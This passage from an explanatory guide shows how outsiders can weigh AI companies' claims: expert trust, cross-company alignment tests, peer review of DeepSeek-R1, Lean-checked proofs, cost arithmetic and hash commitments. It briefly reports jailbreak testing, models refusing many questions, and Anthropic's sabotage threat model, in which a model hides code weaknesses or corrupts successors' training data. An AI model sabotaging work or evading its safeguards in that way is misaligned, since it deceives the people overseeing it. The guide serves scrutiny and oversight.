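| The same, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
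| Factual questions answered correctly, immediately | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| The same, four weeks later | 64.5% | 66.7% |

Students learned about as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, but at first they were less willing to accept the distrusted sources' conclusions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source, so they stopped discounting it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Someone who rightly doubts a company's claim at launch may treat it as common knowledge a month later, so it helps to write the source next to the claim.

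The experiment can't separate the effect of competence from that of honesty, because the trusted sources generally had more of both. Oppenheimer knew more about atomic energy than *Pravda*'s journalists did, and he also had less reason to mislead Americans about it. The researchers also didn't include a neutral source, so the trusted sources may have raised acceptance, the distrusted ones may have lowered it, or both. The pattern also varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine.

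### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. Secrecy affects some of these much more than others.

Withholding details does the most harm to arguments. Goldman called a statement esoteric if a layperson can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can. Another doctor can usually check an esoteric statement in medicine. But if a company writes that its model failed an internal virology test and publishes neither the questions nor the answers, an outside virologist can't check that statement any more than a layperson can.

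Goldman also proposed that people who can't follow the details of a debate can judge it indirectly. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. He warned that a quick, smooth answer may only reflect practice in debating. Withheld evidence makes this method less fair, because critics who haven't seen the data can't point out the mistakes in it. A reader can still notice whether the company answers questions that don't require it to reveal a secret. For example, Anthropic could have explained, without naming a victim, how it calculated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign.

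Readers' judgement of an argument may also depend on the name attached to it. Hovland and Weiss asked students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. Students who already agreed with the article and saw a trusted name said yes in 71.7% of cases, compared with 36.7% for students who read the same articles but didn't already agree and saw a distrusted name.

Anyone can look up a named author's degrees and earlier papers, even when a company withholds details about its system. Goldman treated such credentials as a kind of agreement, because a university that awards a degree certifies that the holder has mastered the methods other experts use. Credentials show that the authors were capable of running a good test, but not that the company gave them enough time or that its managers published what they found.

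A company's interests are also easy to discover, because it can't hide that it sells the model. Goldman cited a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement by assessing the experts when experts disagree. This is a serious problem for someone who has to pick a side, but a person reading a company's report often doesn't have to. They can keep their estimate of how likely a claim is close to what it was before they read the report, until someone independent has examined the claim.

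### Why many signatures add little

A long list of authors may add little support for a claim if most of them are just repeating what one of them believes. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers repeat him.

Let H be a claim, X the first author's endorsement of it and Y the second author's. The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is

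P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last factor measures what the second author adds. A blind follower signs whether or not H is true, so the factor is 1/1. Goldman pointed out that the follower doesn't have to agree every time. If a colleague signs 80% of the first author's true claims and 80% of the false ones, the factor is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1.

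Real co-authors may be slightly more careful. If a colleague would sign 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, their signature multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.06. A refusal to sign would be stronger evidence. It would halve the odds, because the colleague would refuse 10% of false claims and 5% of true ones. But readers seldom hear of refusals, since the colleague's name is just missing from the author list.

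*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in the journal *Nature*. It credits nearly 200 people, all of whom did the work as members of DeepSeek's team. The long list suggests a large project, but it adds little to the credibility of any one result, because most of those people probably worked on other parts. A few have since moved to universities or other employers. They could now dispute the paper with less risk, so it counts for slightly more that they are still listed as authors.

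In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general. He objects that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's formula allows exceptions, since followers may have chosen carefully whom to follow. If a leading scientist examined several companies' methods before joining one of them, her trust in her new colleagues is some evidence that they are reliable, even if she never checks their next report. But her signature on a particular claim still adds much less than a check of that claim would.

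Goldman described two ways a second expert's agreement can add real support to a claim. The second expert can investigate the question separately, or can check the first expert's reasons for flaws the first expert missed. Two AI companies tried the first approach in 2025 by testing each other's models, and DeepSeek had outside critics examine its reasons through peer review.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

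In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests and published the results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. A version of Claude produced thousands of simulated conversations, some of which tested whether a model would help a criminal or agree with a deluded user. Claude then scored the behaviour. Bowman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more often helped with harmful requests, including those for drug recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks.

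OpenAI (2025) also gave its rival credit, reporting that Claude models slightly outperformed o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In one jailbreak test, the gap between Claude and o3 disappeared once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

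Praise from a competitor is stronger evidence than praise from a colleague. Suppose OpenAI's statement that o3 behaves at least as well as Claude has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which moves a reader from 50% to 60%. Anthropic would rather not concede the point, so suppose it would do so with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Its concession then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the reader's confidence from 60% to 90%. OpenAI wrote that it had found similar results internally, and it fairly described Anthropic's findings as "external validation" that "reinforces them".

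But the tests weren't completely independent. The companies exchanged results before publication, saying this was to avoid misunderstandings, and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its own models. That gave both a reason to be polite. They also share an interest in the conclusion that today's models are safe enough to sell. Goldman warned that agreement within a field is weaker evidence when the whole field shares a bias. Anthropic's finding that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned" suited both, so it deserves less weight than Anthropic's concession about o3.

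The tests also had technical limits. Claude usually didn't know which model it was scoring, but it might still have preferred answers that resembled its own. Bowman and colleagues called their 250 starting prompts fairly arbitrary and warned that the absolute scores had no meaning. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed attacks that people had developed against particular OpenAI models, so the test may have been easier for Claude. Neither company claimed to offer an exact comparison.

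Anthropic's post is also inconsistent about o4-mini. The summary groups it with o3 as doing as well as Claude or better, but a later passage groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as doing worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) follows the later passage. A reader can therefore be more confident in the result for o3 than for o4-mini.

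### Peer review of DeepSeek-R1

In peer review, a journal asks outside specialists, called referees, to criticise a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Companies that develop large language models seldom submit their models to this process. DeepSeek did so for R1, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2025.

R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, without showing it worked examples written by people. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

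The published paper has a long supplement that describes the training method, gives the total training cost, and includes a safety report and tests on fresh problems, whose answers the model can't have memorised during training. The paper also reports unfavourable results for the final model. For example, R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

Guo and colleagues rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when R1 was combined with DeepSeek's risk control system. The moderate rating is more useful to many users, since someone who downloads the model may run it without that system.

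Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers stated on the record, in response to the referees' questions, that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples that those models had generated.

DeepSeek published only samples of the training data, so the referees couldn't confirm its denial of copying. The company would very probably have denied copying whether or not it had done so, which keeps the likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio is a little above 1 because a false statement to a journal would embarrass the authors if a former employee exposed it. The denial also doesn't rule out that text from OpenAI's models reached R1 in other ways, such as through web pages in the data for the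 underlying model.

Peer review improves some claims much more than others. Referees can ask for a missing comparison, notice that a conclusion goes beyond the results, and insist on a clearer account of the method, but they generally take the authors' word for what happened inside the company. DeepSeek had also released the model, so outsiders could check its performance. Epoch AI got a nearly identical result on GPQA Diamond, which is better evidence for the reported score than any referee's approval.

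In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed DeepSeek's paper, said the company had "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve its methods. He thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a researcher in AI governance questions the paper's claims of innovation and low cost, as well as its peer review, and recommends compulsory documentation of data and independent audits, which would address the part of the work that the referees couldn't see.

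### Which field a claim belongs to

Building a language model takes skill in mathematics, software and managing very large computers, but it doesn't make anyone an authority on epidemics, employment or investigating cyberattacks. Many of the most important statements in a company's report combine the company's own field with another, and a reader should separate the two.

A developer can measure whether its model completes 40% of an accountant's usual tasks. The share of accountants who lose their jobs could be different, because employers might lower their prices and attract more work, or give accountants new tasks. Labour economists study those responses. A developer can also test whether a model answers questions about viruses, but estimating how many people an outbreak would kill requires an epidemiologist.

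Companies can hire such specialists, so the reader should check who did the work rather than assume that a technology company had none. If the report credits a biologist with the biology section, there is less reason to doubt the company's competence, though the biologist now shares its interests.

Outside specialists at SecureBio corrected the impression left by OpenAI's 2025 report on o3. Their harder virology test showed an improvement over o1 that OpenAI's easier format had apparently hidden. The specialists knew better than OpenAI which format would show a difference, and they needed only access to the two models, not confidential information.

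The security specialists who criticised Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign had no indicators of compromise to examine, so they could say what was missing but could not confirm or refute the main story. A specialist's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence for a company's account only if the company released enough detail for the specialist to have found one.

### Building a track record

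Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a layperson's best evidence. Only experts can assess many statements when they are first made, but laypeople can check them later. In 2001, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who makes many such predictions correctly must know something that most people don't.

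AI companies often make statements that outsiders can check later. Outsiders can't check the score of an unreleased model, but they can often repeat the test once the model is on sale. No expertise is needed to see whether a company published a document by the date it promised. A reader can keep a list of such statements, recording the exact wording, the date, when each became checkable and what happened. A saved copy of the page helps to show later changes. OpenAI's changes to Astra's scores came to light only when Forlini compared archived versions.

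A count of kept and broken promises should leave out vague ones. OpenAI said it planned to show outside parties more about GPT-4 but gave no names or date, so a reader can hardly tell whether it did, and the plan should earn it no credit. StarCoder2's developers promised an emissions estimate for their largest model, which was specific enough to count, and they appear not to have kept that promise.

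A short record of true claims is weaker evidence than it seems. If all 20 of a company's checkable claims were true, its real error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a company with that rate would make 20 claims without an error about 5% of the time. A record is also better evidence about claims of the same kind. A company has more reason to be careful with a benchmark score that outsiders can repeat than with a description of its internal security, so accuracy about scores is weak evidence of accuracy about security. A record also becomes weaker evidence when the people responsible for it leave the company.

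A company that never corrects anything may be very accurate, or it may not be looking for its mistakes. An announced correction, such as Anthropic's about the speed of the espionage attack, counts in a company's favour, especially if outsiders hadn't found the error. A silent change is less reassuring, even if the new number is right, because readers who saw the old one won't know it was wrong.

The direction of a company's errors can reveal more than their number. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt the company, at least seven of eight would flatter it only 3.5% of the time. A record that lopsided would suggest bias, though not necessarily dishonesty. Staff tend to recheck disappointing results and accept pleasing ones, so more of the flattering errors get published. Outsiders may also look harder for overstatements than for understatements. Whatever the cause, a reader who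 finds such a pattern should discount the company's next flattering number more than its next unflattering one.

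## Checking a claim from outside while the details stay secret

An outsider can check some claims about an AI system without learning how the company built it. How much the reader still has to take on trust depends on the check. For example, anyone with a powerful enough computer can confirm a formal mathematical proof, but a figure for a chatbot's energy use depends on measurements that only the company can make.

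### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, on 372 problems in fields ranging from geometry to computer science. OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Some of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel applies basic rules of logic and rejects any argument with a gap. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

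Suppose a correct proof passes this check nine times in ten, and a faulty one passes once in 10,000. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, which raises a reader's confidence that the proof is correct from 1% to about 99%. The company's financial interest hardly matters, because it doesn't make the kernel more likely to accept a faulty proof.

Readers still have to check what the code proves. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, explains how a Lean statement can differ from the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but leaves out "positive". Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false.

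An expert can easily spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements depend on many more lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of code that it said proved Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

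Lean code accompanies 290 of OpenAI's theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet tested the whole collection systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

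A proof released on 20 November 2026 was tested that way within a day. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with an internal version of Claude, published 17 million lines of Lean code proving the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, using an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

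Anthropic had an unusually strong interest in this result. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the announcement came in the week the company went public. A reader can still accept the proof without trusting Anthropic. But the certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge also claimed a more general result. The code also cannot confirm his account of how much Claude contributed. He said it often "outpaced" him, which reduces his own credit but promotes his employer's product.

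### Unchecked proofs and claims about who did the work

Most of OpenAI's manuscripts have no Lean proof, so readers need an expert to check the argument. Less than 24 hours after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Readers can't tell much about how many errors remain from those found in one day.

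Accounts differ on who noticed the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited its own review, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The difference matters to someone recording the company's corrections.

An unformalised proof still needs to be checked, even when OpenAI is confident in it. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, it judged at least five attempts likely to be correct. It had earlier been confident in an attempt that turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

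Expert review also works only if experts can follow the text. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A paper like that may go months without anyone finding an error only because few people have managed to read it.

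Even a perfect Lean proof doesn't show that the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the solutions in existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. On the website that lists the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. Bloom corrected the claim at once. Searching the literature can expose this kind of mistake.

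The claim that a model worked without human help is harder to check, because a finished proof doesn't show who had the ideas. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) says the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, but credits the model with the mathematical arguments. A reader would need the full prompts and intermediate drafts to judge that division of labour, and would still have to trust that OpenAI had published all of them.

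Some mathematicians suspect that the model did more than OpenAI has said. Infobae reports that several doubted anyone at the company would have thought of certain questions in the October collection, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Others suspect hidden human contributions. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, when OpenAI announced a solution to a case of it in September. They alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on which side is right.

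### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic's claim of a biological discovery in September 2026 raises the same questions, but there is no formal proof to settle even the first. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude searched genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and found a family of them in viruses that infect bacteria. A series of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 units long, lay next to the gene for the enzyme.

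Anthropic said 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's chief executive said he suspected the CRISPR-like system could be a new mechanism for gene editing. But the researchers hadn't determined what the sequences do, and no journal had reviewed the work.

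Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. They had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. The company replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

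Mestre's complaint makes the existence of the system more credible. He wants credit, so he has an interest in saying he discovered it first, but he has no obvious reason to support Anthropic's description of the DNA. Other biologists can look for the repeated pattern in the sequences. Experiments will have to show whether the system is useful for gene editing.

His complaint makes it less likely that Anthropic was first, and dated drafts or laboratory records could settle that question. It is much harder to determine whether Claude reached the result independently. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude noticed the repeats while examining the DNA. These could show what the model did during the search, but not what it had learned in training. To rule out Mestre's explanation, an investigator would need to search the training data, which Anthropic keeps private.

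### Testing a cost figure with arithmetic

Some claims contain enough numbers for a reader to check whether they fit together. DeepSeek gave a well-known example in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It said that training the model had taken 2.788 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour's use of one of the specialised chips that run AI systems. Assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, it put the cost at

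2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

A reader can check the number of hours, which this multiplication doesn't test, by estimating how much calculation the training required. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters.

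DeepSeek reported training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in the main stage, called pre-training, which took 2.664 million of the GPU hours. The number of operations was therefore about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so each chip must have averaged

(3.3 × 10²⁴) / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

That is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. So the chips ran at about 35% of the 16-bit maximum, or 17% of the 8-bit maximum. These rates are plausible, because chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Meta reported roughly 40% of the 16-bit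 maximum for its largest Llama 3 model.

The same method can expose an impossible claim. Even if the chips ran at their 8-bit maximum, training would take about 460,000 GPU hours, so a claim of 300,000 would have to be wrong unless DeepSeek had used fewer tokens or active parameters. But the check can't show that the reported number is exact. If training had taken 4 million hours, the chips would have averaged 23% of their 16-bit maximum, which is also possible.

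The check still relies partly on DeepSeek's word. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because the company released the model, but they can't count the training tokens. DeepSeek could have misreported the tokens too, to make a false number of hours look reasonable. Still, publishing several related numbers makes lying harder, because they all have to stay consistent with one another and with whatever outsiders learn later.

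Many readers misunderstood what the $5.576 million covered. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and uses a rental price for the chips instead of their purchase price. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million, although the company could use them for other projects too. The figure is therefore a credible estimate of the final training run's cost at rental prices, but a poor guide to what DeepSeek had to spend to be able to do that run.

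### Missing denominators and misleading averages

A correct number can be of little use to readers who don't know what it is a share or an average of. When OpenAI published its ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If the model had failed on nine problems for each one it solved, the cost per solution, including the failed attempts, would have been up to $20,000.

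In October, OpenAI added that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant enough. The 372 groups of results equal about 9% of the number of problems, but this isn't exactly a success rate because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. The company also said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used as much, each published group would represent about 32 hours of such thinking.

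The mathematician Andrew Sutherland asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well, according to Infobae. Outsiders can't tell from the total of 4,000 which kinds of problems the model fails to solve, but a list would show them.

Energy figures have a similar problem. In August 2025, Google reported in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for about a minute and a half. Google included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling and other overheads. Counting only active AI chips would have given about 0.10 Wh, so the company chose the less flattering method.

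That choice makes the figure more credible, but the median is still not a good guide to total energy use. Half of all prompts use more energy than the median, and readers can't tell from it how much more. Google's procedure also hides some of the variation. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

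Suppose that 70% of prompts go to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh, and 30% go to a larger one averaging 5 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is

0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 5 ≈ 1.67 Wh

The mean is about seven times the median. If the larger model's consumption doubled, the mean would rise to about 3.2 Wh and the median would stay the same. A reader needs the mean and the number of prompts to calculate the app's total electricity use, but Google published neither.

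The figure also excludes training, images and video, and the energy that users' devices consume. Critics also objected to Google's figures for water and carbon. Shaolei Ren, who studies the environmental effects of computing at the University of California, Riverside, pointed out that the water figure left out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. The carbon figure counted Google's clean energy purchases, so it was lower than one based on the local electricity supply.

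Google's disclosure was still much more useful than OpenAI's. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He gave no method and didn't say which models or kinds of query the average covered. A reader can't conclude that Gemini used less energy than ChatGPT, because Google gave a median and said what energy use it counted, while Altman gave an average without saying what it counted.

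### Sealed commitments

A company that can't publish evidence yet can sometimes prove later that it already had the evidence. In 1676, the English scientist Robert Hooke wanted credit for a discovery about springs without revealing it, so he published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later, he rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force". The sentence was hard to work out from the letters beforehand, and Hooke would have struggled to claim a different discovery later because its description would have had to use the same letters.

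Computers do this much more securely with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that produces the same string.

Publishing a hash is useful when an AI company says that its model has found serious flaws in other companies' software. Publishing the details would help attackers until the software's makers had repaired the flaws. Instead, the company can write a report on each flaw and publish only the report's hash. Once a repair is available, it releases the report. Anyone can then calculate the report's hash, and a match with the published one shows that the company hasn't altered the report since.

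If the text is short or predictable, the company should add a long random string before calculating the hash, and reveal the string with the text. Otherwise an outsider could calculate the hashes of likely texts, such as "The flaw is in program X", until one matched.

A hash doesn't show that the report is true, because a company could just as easily commit to a report of an imaginary flaw. Readers learn little until the company releases the report and an expert can check it. A match also doesn't show who found the flaw, or whether a model found it without help. Mestre and his colleagues could have used a hash to prove that they had described the enzyme system before Anthropic did, but not that Claude had learned about it from them.

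The company could also publish hashes of more texts than it ever intends to reveal. For example, someone who wants to look like a good forecaster can commit to ten conflicting predictions and reveal only the one that comes true. Readers should therefore count the hashes whose texts are still secret and ask for a date by which the company will reveal each text.

Suppose a company publishes hashes of 1,000 flaw reports, and a year later it has released 40 of the reports, all describing real flaws. If outsiders chose those 40 at random, readers could be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the 1,000 were false. If the company chose them, the other 960 could all be false. Requiring the company to release each report when the repair comes out falls between these cases. The company doesn't control the timing, but only real flaws get repaired, so the released reports will be true more often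 than the rest.

### Whether customers get the model that the company tested

Even an accurate test result may not apply to the model on sale. Meta, for example, promoted scores from a Llama 4 variant that developers couldn't get. Most customers of commercial models send prompts over the internet to the company's computers, so they can't see whether the answer came from a smaller model or from a compressed version that stores each parameter less precisely to save money.

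Comparing many answers is a better way to identify a model than asking for its name, since the company can instruct any model to give any name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a commercial service and from a reference copy of the model that they ran themselves, then tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. Individual answers vary by chance, but a different model produces some words and phrases more or less often.

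The test typically detected a changed model about 77% of the time, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. The researchers then examined 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the versions Meta had released. A difference could come from compression, a software error or an undisclosed setting, so it doesn't prove that a service was cheating customers. But in each case, Meta's own test results may not apply to the service.

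This method needs a reference copy of the model, which outsiders can't get if the developer keeps the weights secret. They can still save answers on the day of release and compare them with later ones. This may reveal that the model has changed, but it can't show whether the released model was the one the company had tested.

To avoid detection, a company could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the advertised model answers 80% of questions correctly and the substitute answers 70%. If the company replaces the model completely, a tester needs about 290 questions before the change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. If the company replaces the model for one request in ten, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, and the tester needs about 25,500 questions before and after. *Are You Getting What You Pay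 For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that partial substitution and compressed models are hard to detect with tests based on answers alone.

Secure hardware could reduce the need for such tests. The company would publish a hash of the weights it tested, and a protected part of the chip would sign a statement that weights with the same hash had produced the customer's answer. The weights would stay secret. An older OpenAI post recommended developing secure hardware so that outsiders could verify AI developers' claims. Customers would have to trust the chip's maker instead of the AI company, and they would still need to know about any filters or hidden instructions around the model.

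### Measures of internal automation

None of these methods works for some of the most consequential claims. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", and put the share for August at 26%. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders can't check them because they have no access to the work.

The number depends heavily on how Anthropic counts. Suppose Claude leads 26 of every 100 tasks, and each of those takes two hours while each of the others takes 20. Claude then leads 26% of the work if Anthropic counts tasks, but only about 3% if it counts hours.

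It also depends on how accurate the ratings are. Let x be the true share of tasks that Claude leads. If the rating models recognise 90% of those tasks but wrongly count 20% of the others as led by Claude, the reported share is

0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.7x

A reported share of 26% would mean x is about 8.6%. If the raters wrongly counted 10% of the others, x would be 20%. These error rates are invented, but they show how a modest tendency to give Claude too much credit could produce much of the reported figure. Comparisons between months are more reliable if the raters make the same mistakes each time, and less reliable if Anthropic changes the rating model in between.

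OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. An outsider could give such tasks to one of OpenAI's public models, but a failure would be weak evidence against OpenAI's claim, because the internal system may be more capable or have better tools, and OpenAI's researchers may choose tasks that suit it.

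Companies benefit from claims of faster research because they suggest faster growth. The claims may also bring stricter regulation, so a reader can't treat them purely as advertising. Zvi's *AI #193*, a newsletter about AI, quotes an amended version of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic wrote the definition and makes the measurements, and because of the word "may", the warning could be accurate even if the company never meets the definition.

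Anthropic could make its index easier to judge by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks and publishing how often they disagreed with the models. Readers could then estimate the true share with the formula above. They would still have to trust Anthropic that the sample was random and that the raters had not seen the models' answers when they rated it.

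## Reviewers who are shown the withheld material

When the public can't check a company's claim, such as Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads, the company can show confidential evidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a judgement of the claim. The value of that judgement depends on how much the reviewer saw and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing an unfavourable finding.

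### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting its successors' training data. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

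METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how the non-profit checked that conclusion. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, which marked the passages it planned to redact and showed the replacement text. Anthropic also shared an internal team's review of the draft, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

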